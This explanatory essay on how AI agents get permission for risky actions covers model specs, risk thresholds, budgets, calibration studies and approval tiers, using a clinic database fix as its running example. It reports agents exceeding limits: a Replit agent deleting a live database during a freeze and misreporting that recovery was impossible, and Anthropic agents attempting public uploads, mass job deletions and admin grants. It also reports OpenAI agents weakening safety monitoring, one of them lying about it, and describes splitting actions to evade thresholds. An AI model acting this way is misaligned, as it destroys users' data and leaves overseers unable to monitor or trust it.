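The agent always needs approval before writing to the rest of the scientist's home folder, because an edit there could change the agent's permissions. It also needs approval before submitting a workflow (a large set of linked computing jobs), even if the scientist has turned off questions about routine commands.

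In one case, a scientist was using the system to reconstruct the image of the black hole in the galaxy M87. Two runs failed because three old software packages hadn't been built properly. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the packages with the scientist's approval and resubmitted the work, and all 55 jobs succeeded. The scientist had typed only two prompts. If the decision had been bad, the scientist would have lost some results and computing time, and the facility and its other users would have lost a share of the machine. The scientist was therefore a reasonable person to ask, though not the only one bearing the risk.

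Records that name the scientist make it easy to find out whose agent did something, but they don't show that the scientist understood the risk. An edit in a project folder carries the same name whether or not anyone looked at it. Thareja and colleagues have not yet let agents carry out any class of action automatically, because they first want evidence that agents can do so without human correction. They built a way to collect that evidence by asking scientists after a repaired run whether the agent's suggestion had worked, but had no answers yet to analyze.

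Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives similar advice to companies that build their own agents. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* calls for explicit human approval of high-risk or irreversible actions. The reviewer should see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of what the agent has done. Most users see much less in a permission prompt. The guidance bases the choice of reviewer on the operator's needs and includes no step for consulting the people who would be hurt.

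### Whose instructions come first?

A permission prompt is only useful if the agent knows whose answer counts. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on this for their models.

OpenAI's rules, set out in its Model Spec, rank whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, gave the order as OpenAI, then the developer, then the user. A developer is a business that builds something with OpenAI's model, so the clinic's developer, or operator, would be the software company. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, but kept that order. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

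OpenAI doesn't want its models to overrule this order for the good of society. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good, it would be judging moral questions for everyone. That is a fair worry about a company with so many users. OpenAI's policy also means that an agent will sometimes carry out a decision it has reason to think is bad, provided the decision stays within OpenAI's limits.

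Anthropic's constitution uses the same order but treats it as a rough guide, not a strict ranking. It is more explicit about what an operator may do to a user. An operator can restrict what Claude does but can't turn Claude against a user's basic interests. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and direct them to emergency services if a life is at risk.

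Under those rules, the software company could forbid the clinic's agent from installing any fixes. The agent should still tell the owner that it can't install this one. These protections don't cover the patients, who aren't users and so depend on Anthropic's more general request that Claude weigh other people's interests.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be especially careful just before a destructive, irreversible action, since a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then. It also asks Claude to avoid waiting idly on long tasks, for instance by making choices that someone can reverse later. The clinic's agent did much of this when it made a backup and tested the fix on a copy.

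OpenAI addresses dangerous actions through rules on side effects, meaning consequences of a task beyond the one the user asked for. OpenAI (2025) wanted models to limit the harm from their own errors by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the "root" level, which only OpenAI can change, to the "user" level, where a user can explicitly override it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets this change but also reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that the move changes nothing in practice because users could already do much the same.

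Even if that assessment is right, the new arrangement lets a user waive a precaution that may protect other people. The clinic's owner, for example, could tell an agent not to worry about side effects when the patients' records are at stake. OpenAI's other rules limit the damage somewhat, because models must still respect its firm safety boundaries and consider the people their actions affect. Under a separate root-level rule, models must treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

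Both companies give users more freedom over risks to themselves. If someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to them, Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favor autonomy. OpenAI wants its model to point out what the user may have overlooked, then let the user decide. Someone experimenting on their own home computer can easily meet the condition that the danger is only to them, but someone who runs a clinic rarely can.

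According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the revised Model Spec also lets a model help users think about what they would want on reflection, but forbids it to treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have made. A commander may have to guess what thirty soldiers would say about a bomb, but an OpenAI agent is supposed to check with its user even when it is fairly sure the user would say yes.

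OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgment in situations that the instructions don't explicitly address. These two demands conflict when the user is asleep. The agent might judge that it should install the fix and that the owner would probably agree, but it still wouldn't have the owner's permission.

### Agents that harmed their own principals

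In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders, was building an app with an agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period with no changes, and told the agent not to act without his approval. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. By Lemkin's account, the agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but that was wrong.

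The agent had permission only in the narrow sense that it was technically able to change the database. Lemkin had expressly withdrawn permission to use that ability, and nobody had accepted the risk of losing the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating live databases from the ones its agent works on. Replit could presumably have done this earlier, so much of the danger was avoidable, as it was for the soldiers without foxholes at Saint-Lô, and not residual.

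Claude Code's auto mode partly addresses this kind of failure. When a user writes "don't push" or "wait until I review," the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes it may now proceed. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, so it may be lost if the conversation grows so long that the software has to condense it. Anthropic advises users who want a firm guarantee to forbid the action with a rule, which applies in every mode.

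Anthropic has had near misses of its own. Anthropic describes three cases inside the company, published in August 2026, in which the classifier stopped an agent before it did any damage:

- An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- An agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had lined up deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.
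- An employee wanted an account that could read billing information, and the agent chose a role with complete administrative control.

In the billing and upload cases, somebody had approved a smaller act than the one the agent attempted. Permission to share a report with colleagues doesn't cover showing it to everyone, though the two can seem similar to an agent trying to finish a task. In the cluster case, the employee running the session may have had no authority to accept the risk at all. The training jobs presumably belonged to other people at the company, and that employee's explicit approval would not have counted as theirs.

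In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission to do so. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be harmless, the result of agents trying too hard to complete their tasks, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

The people who instructed the agents in these cases had asked for ordinary work, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they meant to accept a loss of monitoring or had the authority to. The developer was the principal most directly exposed, because its staff use monitoring to find out what the agents are doing. A false denial makes this worse, because anyone who later had to decide whether to keep the agent running would be judging the risk on wrong information, much as the commander at Arghandab was.

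Later that month, the revised Model Spec added a section under which models should actively support human oversight and report signs that it has been compromised. Mowshowitz welcomes the section and notes a new instruction not to get around restrictions by delegating the forbidden act to another agent. Both should help with an agent that knows it is breaking a rule, but they will do less for one that regards switching off a monitor as part of its job.

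## Can a numerical risk threshold govern an agent's actions?

Today's permission rules mostly sort an agent's actions by type. Claude Code's classifier, for example, blocks a mass deletion without estimating how likely it is to do harm. The danger-close rule instead requires the commander to decide once the estimated risk to a soldier passes a stated figure. Researchers have proposed numerical rules for AI agents too. A numerical rule needs a reliable risk estimate for each action, and most of the difficulties below come from getting one.

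### A mandate and a required level of confidence

In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose that an agent act alone only inside a "delegation envelope," a formally defined set of actions that people have authorized in advance. In the simplest kind of envelope, each condition is either met or not. In their example, an agent that rebooks business trips may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200; otherwise it must ask.

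A fare is easy to check, but an instruction like "keep the system secure" needs interpretation. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a second kind of envelope, in which the agent must be confident enough that the action meets every condition of its mandate. The required confidence rises with the severity of the action. Without its time subscripts, the test is:

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) | h, K] ≥ α(R(a))

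Pr means probability, ∧ means "and," and the vertical bar means "given."

| Symbol | Meaning | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| a | The proposed action | Installing the fix on the live server |
| K | The mandate, which covers the task, evidence, method and authority | The owner's instructions and the software company's rules |
| h | What has happened so far | The warning, the backup and the successful test |
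| σ(a) | The action is what the person asked for | The fix counts as keeping the system secure |
| ε(a) | The action rests on acceptable evidence | The notice is genuine and current |
| π(a) | The action follows a permitted method | The agent has made a backup and can restore it |
| ι(a) | The agent has the authority to do it | The agent may change the live database |
| R(a) | A score for how serious the action is | High, because patients depend on the records |
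| α | The rule that turns severity into a required probability, which never falls as severity rises | Perhaps 99.9 percent for patient records |

The envelope contains every available action that passes the test. Suppose the clinic's agent is 99 percent sure that the fix is what the owner meant, 99.9 percent sure of the evidence, 99 percent sure of the method and 95 percent sure of its authority. If these are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 93 percent. An operator might require 90 percent for a change the agent can easily reverse and 99.9 percent for a change to live patient records. At 93 percent, the agent could reorganize a folder but not install the fix.

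More testing wouldn't help much here, because most of the doubt is about authority. Armesto and Kolb make the general point that extra searching and reasoning help when the answer is uncertain, but an agent that lacks permission has to ask someone who can give it.

The formula measures the chance that an action is within the mandate, not the chance that it goes well. An agent could be almost certain that the owner wants the fix and has authorized it, yet the fix could still scramble the records. Severity raises the confidence required, but the formula doesn't account for the probability of damage unless someone writes it into the mandate, for example as "install a fix only if the chance of corrupting records is below 0.1 percent." The agent then needs to be, say, 99.9 percent sure that the chance of damage is below 0.1 percent, which is hard to establish from an estimate.

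Armesto and Kolb offer a framework without experiments, but they suggest a useful test of rewording the mandate without changing its meaning to see whether the envelope changes. If an agent may install the fix when told to keep the system "secure" but not when told to keep it "protected," nobody should rely on its envelope.

### Scoring a tool call

Surapani and colleagues want software to score the risk just before an agent uses a tool. The score would reflect what the action does, how sensitive the data or system is, whether untrusted text may have influenced the agent, whether the chain of delegation has gaps, and whether the agent is behaving unusually. An otherwise permitted action with a high score would need another approval or more detailed logging. *AURA* (2025) describes a similar system that scores each action on several dimensions and combines the weighted scores into one figure.

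Combining risk scores into one number can hide a severe risk. Suppose an agent is about to email patients' records to an outside address, and the system scores five kinds of risk from 0 to 100 and weights them equally. The action might score 100 for the sensitivity of the data and 20 for each of the other four, an average of 36. If the operator requires approval only for scores above 50, the agent will send the records without approval.

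Surapani and colleagues therefore want fixed checks that no score can override for anything that policy flatly forbids, such as sending personal data outside the organization without explicit approval. Another reason for fixed checks is that attackers can try repeatedly. If a defense against hidden instructions fails 3 percent of the time, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once.

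Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, describe their company's version of such checks. Their software sorts an agent's commands into 33 classes without using an AI model, so an attacker has no model to manipulate. An agent with a good enough record can gain standing permission to run commands in some classes, but 13 classes always require approval.

Fixed rules can cause harm by making an agent wait. A ban on changing live systems at night, for example, would leave the flaw in the clinic's server unfixed until morning. Bans work best where waiting does little harm or where nobody involved has the right to accept the harm the banned action might cause.

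### The clinic's numbers

Suppose the agent estimates that the fix has a 0.4 percent chance of scrambling the records, which would cost $200,000. Waiting until the owner wakes at eight has a 1 percent chance of letting in an intruder, which would cost $500,000. The expected loss, meaning the chance multiplied by the cost, is $800 for the fix and $5,000 for waiting, so installing the fix looks better by $4,200.

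Now suppose the operator's rules require a person to decide on any action with more than a 0.1 percent chance of serious harm. The fix has a 0.4 percent chance, so the agent must ask even though it calculates that going ahead is better.

This can be sensible because the threshold determines who decides, while the expected losses help that person choose. The owner may well look at the figures and tell the agent to install the fix. But the owner may also know things the calculation omits, such as that tomorrow's patients are mostly people whose doses need checking, or that the receptionist keeps a printed copy of the week's appointments. The calculation also assigns a monetary value to harm to patients, and it isn't clear that an agent should set that value.

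The agent's estimates may also be wrong. On expected loss alone, waiting becomes the better choice once the fix's chance of failure passes 2.5 percent ($5,000 ÷ $200,000), about six times the agent's estimate. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the agent has misread the notice and the true figure is 10 percent. The fix would then have an expected loss of $20,000, and an owner who caught the mistake and chose to wait would reduce the expected loss by $15,000. Because the mistake occurs in only 1 case in 20, the chance to catch it is worth $750 on average.

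If the danger from intruders is spread evenly over the six hours until eight, a fifteen-minute call to the owner adds about $210 to the expected loss. At these figures, the call is worth making if the owner would notice the mistake, but not if the owner would take an hour to answer.

The operator also has to decide which options the threshold covers. If waiting has a 1 percent chance of serious harm, ten times the threshold, a rule that covers only actions still lets the agent wait without asking anyone, even when acting would be safer. The rule should also cover doing nothing, so that a person decides whenever no option is below the threshold.

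A single percentage also ignores the size of the harm. Under a 0.1 percent threshold, an agent could accept a 0.05 percent chance of losing $50 million, an expected loss of $25,000, but not a 1 percent chance of losing $100. The danger-close threshold mostly avoids this problem because it covers one kind of harm, the incapacitation of a soldier. An agent's mistakes range from a misnamed file to a missed dose of medication, so an operator needs stricter limits for worse harms.

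### Small risks add up

If an agent takes 200 actions, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. To keep the total near 1 percent, each action could carry a risk of only about 1 in 20,000. An agent can therefore stay within a per-action threshold and still create much more risk over a week than anyone intended.

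*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes keeping a running total of estimated losses. Before each action, software outside the agent estimates the loss that would remain after any refunds or repairs and adds it to the totals for the agent, the workflow and the whole organization. If any total would exceed its budget, the software refuses the action or refers it to a person.

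Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated an organization with fifty purchasing agents, each of which could place orders of up to $50,000. The organization wanted no more than $250,000 at risk in a day. When a price alert led all the agents to buy at once, each order was within its own limit, but together they put an average of 2.4 times the intended amount at risk. With a thousand agents, the average was 48 times the intended amount. A budget kept the total within the limit in all 300 runs, but it let through only 14 percent of the orders in the rush, and later orders had to wait until the budget was renewed.

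The budget works only if the software deducts the right amount for each action. When it deducted half the correct amount, the organization went over its limit in 32 percent of runs. When one event both caused the rush and cut the share of money the agents could recover from 75 to 25 percent, the organization went over in 59 percent of runs, although the running total still looked safe.

Rare disasters are also hard to count against a risk budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation charges each action its 95th-percentile loss, the amount that the loss will not exceed in 95 cases out of 100. The clinic's fix causes no loss in 99.6 cases out of 100, so its charge would be zero, and an agent could install it at any number of clinics without using any of the budget. At the 99.9th percentile, the charge would be the full $200,000. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that this may be the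 wrong measure and mention expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, as an alternative. Over the worst 5 percent of cases, the fix loses $16,000 on average, which seems a more reasonable charge.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) borrows a similar method from insurance. The method prices each action before the agent takes it and deducts the price from a reserve. If the reserve is too low, the agent must choose something safer or refer the action to someone else.

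A shared budget would be especially useful to the software company that runs the clinic's system. If its agents look after 500 clinics with the same old database, installing the fix everywhere in one night has an expected loss of $400,000. Each clinic's agent would report the same 0.4 percent, so no report would show the total.

### Splitting a task to stay under the line

Suppose the clinic's agent installs the fix in five parts, each with an independent 0.08 percent chance of scrambling something. Each part passes a 0.1 percent threshold, but together they carry the original 0.4 percent risk. Agents routinely divide work into steps, so this can happen even if the agent isn't trying to get around the rule.

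Armesto and Kolb propose a separate condition on the whole sequence of steps, covering things like their order and cumulative risk. For example, a company might let an employee both draft and approve payments, but not draft and approve the same payment. Checking each step alone would miss a violation of this rule.

Budgets help limit the risk from split actions because splitting an action doesn't reduce its total charge. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, attackers divided a $1.5 million transfer into small orders. All of it got past the limits on individual orders, but only $459,000 got past the budget, however finely they divided it. About $1 million got through when they also passed off final transfers as refundable ones, which carry a lower charge.

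Fixed bans can fail in the same way. Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands to see whether their software would still recognize them. It caught every one they hid inside a longer command. But it missed all three examples in which they split "download this program and run it" into separate commands, because no single command was dangerous.

Assessing the plan as well as the steps would help. The clinic's agent could estimate the risk of the whole fix before starting, and the software could apply that figure to every step until the job is finished. This works only if the plan is complete and the agent follows it.

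### Measuring rare failures

A limit of one failure in a thousand is little use if nobody can tell whether an agent meets it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much testing that takes. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100, a tester needs 299 independent trials without a failure. For 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000, the same number as for checking the danger-close figure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails.

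Organizations may settle for far less evidence. Taneja and Weber examine the rule that an agent can stop asking for permission after ten clean approvals. At the same level of confidence, ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 percent.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, allows a verdict of "inconclusive" for such cases. In one example, an agent must succeed at least 85 percent of the time and passes 45 of 50 trials. That is 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 79 to 96 percent, so the verdict is inconclusive. An operator could treat this result as a reason to keep asking for approval.

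Kaur adds that the trials must resemble the real work. Three thousand clean installations on new databases would reveal little about the clinic's old one. Some models can also recognize a test and behave differently in it, so even a long clean record could be misleading.

Well-chosen tests can replace some of the many ordinary prompts needed to judge whether a system is safe. Kaur imagines a test that a dangerous system fails 90 percent of the time and a safe one fails 10 percent of the time. Passing that test once is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts, if those prompts are used to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 2,000.

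At the clinic, the agent might install the fix on a copy of the system and compare every appointment with the original. If the comparison caught nine in ten cases of the remaining hidden damage, a clean result would cut the chance of scrambled records from 0.4 percent to about 0.04 percent. That risk would be below the threshold, so the agent could install the fix without waking anyone. But someone would first have to establish that the comparison catches that many cases.

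### How accurate are agents' own estimates?

An agent facing a new situation may have no test record and may have to estimate the risk itself. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results. For example, it succeeds at about 90 percent of the tasks it gives a 90 percent chance of success.

Researchers have tested AI models' confidence in their own work on several kinds of task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) had models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a reviewer built on the same model how likely each solution was to be correct. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling, then had it try. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*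 (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on questions about financial documents. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks.

| Model | Task | Stated confidence | Actual success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Programming | 73% | 35% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programming | 77% | 22% | Kaddour and colleagues |
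| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming | 61% | 27% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures | 62% | 10% | Khaitan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial documents | About 98% | About 82% | Sánchez |
| Five open-weight models | Research, halfway through | 77% | 31% | Li and colleagues |

The conjectures probably exaggerate the problem for everyday work, because they are research problems and the model chose the ones it rated most promising, which favors those it had overrated. Sánchez found a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same questions. But GPT-5.6 Sol also stated about 98 percent confidence when reading simple charts, where it was right 97 percent of the time. Since its stated confidence was accurate for the easy task but too high for the hard one, a user couldn't tell from that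 figure alone when to worry.

Some models are underconfident instead. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild existing programs and then score their own work. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself scores in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident and two models were better calibrated than the human tester. An underconfident agent asks more often than it needs to, which is usually the safer error but takes up people's time.

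An agent's confidence may also be less reliable before it finishes a task. Li and colleagues measured how well confidence separated successful attempts from failed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.85 once the agents had finished, but no more than 0.60 halfway through. They attribute this partly to agents switching lines of research, so that early confidence often concerned an approach the agent later dropped. The clinic's agent needs its estimate before it installs the fix, when part of the task still remains.

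These studies are only indirect evidence about risk, because they measure whether an agent succeeds, and an agent can fail without doing harm, as in a failed attempt at a conjecture. The errors they find are also much larger than a 0.1 percent threshold. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent using the eventual results of its attempts, and the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12. That is a big improvement, but an agent at the clinic would have to tell a 0.1 percent risk from a 0.4 percent one.

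An operator can still use poor estimates to rank actions. Khaitan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75 percent chance, and only 5 of the other 70. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that agents' confidence is useful for ranking but needs correction before it can be treated as a probability. So an operator could ignore the agent's exact figures and send a person the 2 percent of actions it rates riskiest. But the agent would then refer the same share of actions however dangerous the conditions were.

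Where past results exist, the operator can use them to correct the estimates. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs, which reduced the average calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex from 42 to 30 percentage points. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the error to 1 point. The correction makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it doesn't make the reviewer better at telling a good solution from a bad one. Showing the agent its own record can also help. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) finds that some models became less overconfident after seeing their past successes and failures, and then made far fewer risky decisions.

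The estimate could also come from something other than the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses a simple separate model to estimate the chance of success from the record of everything the agent did. Asking several large models can be unreliable. Kaddour and colleagues tested three models, each from a different company, on whether they could predict before any work began if an attempt would succeed. The three agreed on 87 percent of the tasks but were right in only 13 percent of those cases.

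### Limits in workplaces and space launches

Regulators have long used numerical limits for risks to life. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggests that no large group of workers should normally face more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The FAA, which licenses American commercial rocket launches, caps the expected number of public casualties at 1 in 10,000 per launch and the risk to any one member of the public at 1 in a million.

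The British limit for workers is one in a thousand, like the danger-close figure, but it covers a whole year. Under that limit, a worker who does 200 dangerous jobs a year could face a risk of only about 1 in 200,000 in each. An operator that applied "one in a thousand" to each potentially lethal action by an agent would allow far more risk than the British limit does. Even when the risk is under the limit, British employers must still reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

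The FAA's two limits would suit agents well. The limit for individuals prevents a launch from putting one person in great danger just because the total risk is low, and the limit on expected casualties prevents many small risks from adding up to a large one. The clinic could set a limit on the risk to each patient and another on the total across all patients.

Workplace limits are fairly easy to check because employers report deaths. In a trade with 100,000 workers, a risk of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 100 deaths a year. The counts show whether a trade exceeds the limit, but setting the limit requires a judgment about how much risk people should have to tolerate.

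Nobody can check the launch limit by counting casualties. Even if each accident hurt only one person, it would take about 30,000 launches without a casualty to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, and the world has made fewer than 10,000 orbital launches. Launch companies instead calculate the risk from factors such as how often similar rockets have failed, where the debris would fall and how many people live there.

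An agent's routine actions are more like the workplace case, because an operator can log many of them and count the failures, while the clinic's fix is more like a launch. Suppose the database's maker reports that the fix scrambled records on 4 of the first 1,000 old installations. That would support the 0.4 percent figure much better than the agent's own impression, although with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1 percent. Even at 1 percent, the fix has an expected loss of $2,000, well below the $5,000 for waiting. The $5,000 figure is harder to support, because nobody has a similar count of unfixed servers that intruders broke into overnight. If the true chance of a break-in were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, waiting would have an expected loss of only $500 and would be the better choice.

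## Who should approve which level of risk?

An agent that has estimated a risk well still needs to know who must approve it. The US Army and NASA specify which officials can approve each level of risk. Designers of AI agents have begun to publish similar schemes, called approval tiers, but most of these schemes give more detail about when an agent must ask for approval than about whom it must ask.

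### Tiers that designers have proposed

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage large computer systems, sorts actions into reading, proposing a change, making a change and deleting. The rule for each depends on where the agent is working. On a development system, the agent may make changes alone. On a live system, it needs approval to change anything and may not delete at all.

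Software can apply that rule easily, but the rule treats a restaurant's menu the same as a clinic's appointment book because each is a "live system." *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) takes more account of the people exposed by rating an agent's "blast radius," or how far harm could spread, from a single user to a whole company or the public. It also considers whether people can undo the agent's actions and whether one action sets off others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also uses blast radius and reversibility, along with the number of steps an agent takes between human checks.

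Both of these schemes assign one tier to the whole agent. This helps a company decide which agents to supervise closely, but it's too crude for approvals. The clinic's agent spends most of the night reading logs and a few minutes changing a database that patients depend on. Under a strict tier, the agent would have to wake the owner before reading log files, while a loose one would let it change the database without asking.

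Surapani and colleagues assign tiers to individual operations. Reading low-risk data needs only a narrow permission and a log. Payments, deletions, permission changes, software deployments and messages to outsiders need fresh approval from the owner. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine, easily reversed tasks. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, agents would get access only for the immediate task and, where appropriate, only with approval from a human or an authorized third party.

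### One possible set of tiers

The tables below are a proposal that combines these ideas with the military and NASA rules. The figures are illustrative, and an operator would need to adjust them. An action belongs in the lowest tier whose limits it fully meets. Harms with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance don't count, since otherwise nearly every action would end up in a high tier.

| Tier | Severity and reversibility | Highest probability allowed | People exposed |
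|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Small losses that someone can undo within a day | No limit | Fewer than ten |
| User | Lasting loss or injury | 1 in 100 for death, otherwise no limit | The user only |
| Shared | Lasting loss, injury or death | 1 in 1,000 for serious injury or death, 1 in 50 for other harm | People whom the user or operator serves |
| Reserved | Any harm beyond the limits above | No limit | Anyone, including outsiders |

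| Tier | Who approves | What the approver must see | When approval expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | The user, by advance authorization | The class of actions and the worst likely result | After 30 days, or when a new warning appears |
| User | The user | The exact action, the alternatives and the risk of each | After one action or one hour |
| Shared | The user, with the agreement of someone who speaks for the people exposed | The same, plus who is exposed and what the agent could not check | After one action or fifteen minutes, or when the estimate changes |
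| Reserved | A named official with authority over the matter, outside the agent's own system | A written case and an independent review | On a date set in the decision |

The tiers, like a numerical threshold, should cover the risk of waiting as well as the risk of acting. An operator would also need to keep a running total of the risk.

The reserved tier follows an argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*. If a harm is irreversible and larger than the organization is willing to bear, detection afterward comes too late. The organization must withhold the permission from the agent or send the action through a separate process with its own authorization and no agents. At the clinic, permanently deleting the only copy of the patients' records would belong in this tier.

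Surapani and colleagues argue that people who are asked only to click "allow" can't see what authority they are lending the agent. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes showing them who asked for the action and why, the exact command, and a preview of what would change. The software would then tie the approval to a code computed from that command. If the agent altered the command, the code would no longer match and the approval would be void.

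That protects against a changed command but not against changed circumstances. If the database's maker issues a second warning ten minutes after the owner approves the fix, the same command now carries a different risk. The approval should also lapse when the risk estimate changes. An approver may also want to withdraw an approval after the agent has begun, and Bucci and Lu want organizations to decide in advance whether an action in progress may finish. Stopping a database fix halfway could be worse than finishing it or never starting.

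### The clinic's fix

Tidying a folder of old log files is a routine action. A restart that might lose some of the owner's unsaved notes belongs in the user tier. The urgent fix and the decision to wait are both harder to assign to a tier.

Suppose the system holds the records of 3,000 patients, and forty of them need a dose checked this week. The fix has a 0.4 percent chance of scrambling the records, which would create a one in ten chance that a missed check seriously injures someone. The fix therefore carries a 1 in 2,500 risk of serious injury. Waiting has a 1 percent chance of letting in an intruder. If one intruder in five locks the system, and a lockout is as dangerous to the forty patients as scrambled records, waiting carries a 1 in 5,000 risk of serious injury.

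Both options are in the shared tier. The fix has the lower expected cost, $800 compared with $5,000 for waiting, but an owner who looked only at the money would miss a conflict between the patients' health and their privacy. Waiting is safer for their health but worse for their privacy, because an intruder could copy all 3,000 records.

The agent's message to the approvers might read:

> The database needs an urgent fix. Installing it now carries a 4 in 1,000 chance of scrambling appointments, which could cause missed dose checks for 40 patients. Waiting until 8:00 carries a 1 in 100 chance of an intruder, who could copy 3,000 patients' details or lock the system. A backup was made at 2:10, and the fix passed a test on a copy of the database. It has not been checked for damage that takes days to appear. Please answer by 2:45.

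The owner can be woken by phone, but somebody must also represent the patients. The doctor on duty for the out-of-hours service is a good candidate because they are already awake, know which treatments can't wait, and have no share in the clinic's profits. They may know nothing about databases, but the most important question here is medical.

The doctor might also suggest first saving a separate list of the forty patients, so the clinic could call them no matter what happened to the database. That would remove most of the health risk from both options and leave privacy as the main concern, which favors the fix.

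If the owner and the doctor still disagree, a veto won't help, because refusing the fix means accepting the risk from intruders. The clinic should name in advance who makes the final choice. When the main danger is to patients' health, that should probably be the doctor.

### Comparing the possible approvers

Five candidates could approve a risk at the clinic, and each has a different weakness.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentive | Availability at 2 a.m. | Exposure to the harm |
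|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner (user) | Knows the clinic and its patients | Wants the clinic open and costs low | Asleep, but may answer the phone | Could lose the business |
| The software company (operator) | Knows the software and how the fix went elsewhere | Wants happy customers and few support calls | Good, if it staffs a night desk | Could lose customers |
| The model's developer | Knows how often the model makes mistakes | Wants people to use and trust the model | Poor, for a single clinic | Could lose reputation |
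| An independent officer | Depends on the briefing | May care most about avoiding blame | Good, with a rota | None |
| Another AI | Depends on the data it receives | Depends on its training and instructions | Nearly constant | None |

The owner is the natural first choice because the owner knows things that no remote expert does. But the owner, unlike the patients, pays for downtime, so the owner's judgment alone isn't enough for the shared tier.

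The operator can see what happened at other clinics, so it has the best evidence about the fix and should supply the estimate even when it doesn't make the decision. The developer is further from the clinic, and developers have often been vague about who accepts risk within their own companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only Microsoft explicitly named risk owners, meaning senior executives with authority over particular risks. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer but didn't specify whether that officer owned all AI risks or only advised on them. Those frameworks cover the dangers of powerful models, which are very different from the risks to a clinic's server, but a developer without a clear owner for its largest risks is poorly placed to accept smaller ones on behalf of people it doesn't know.

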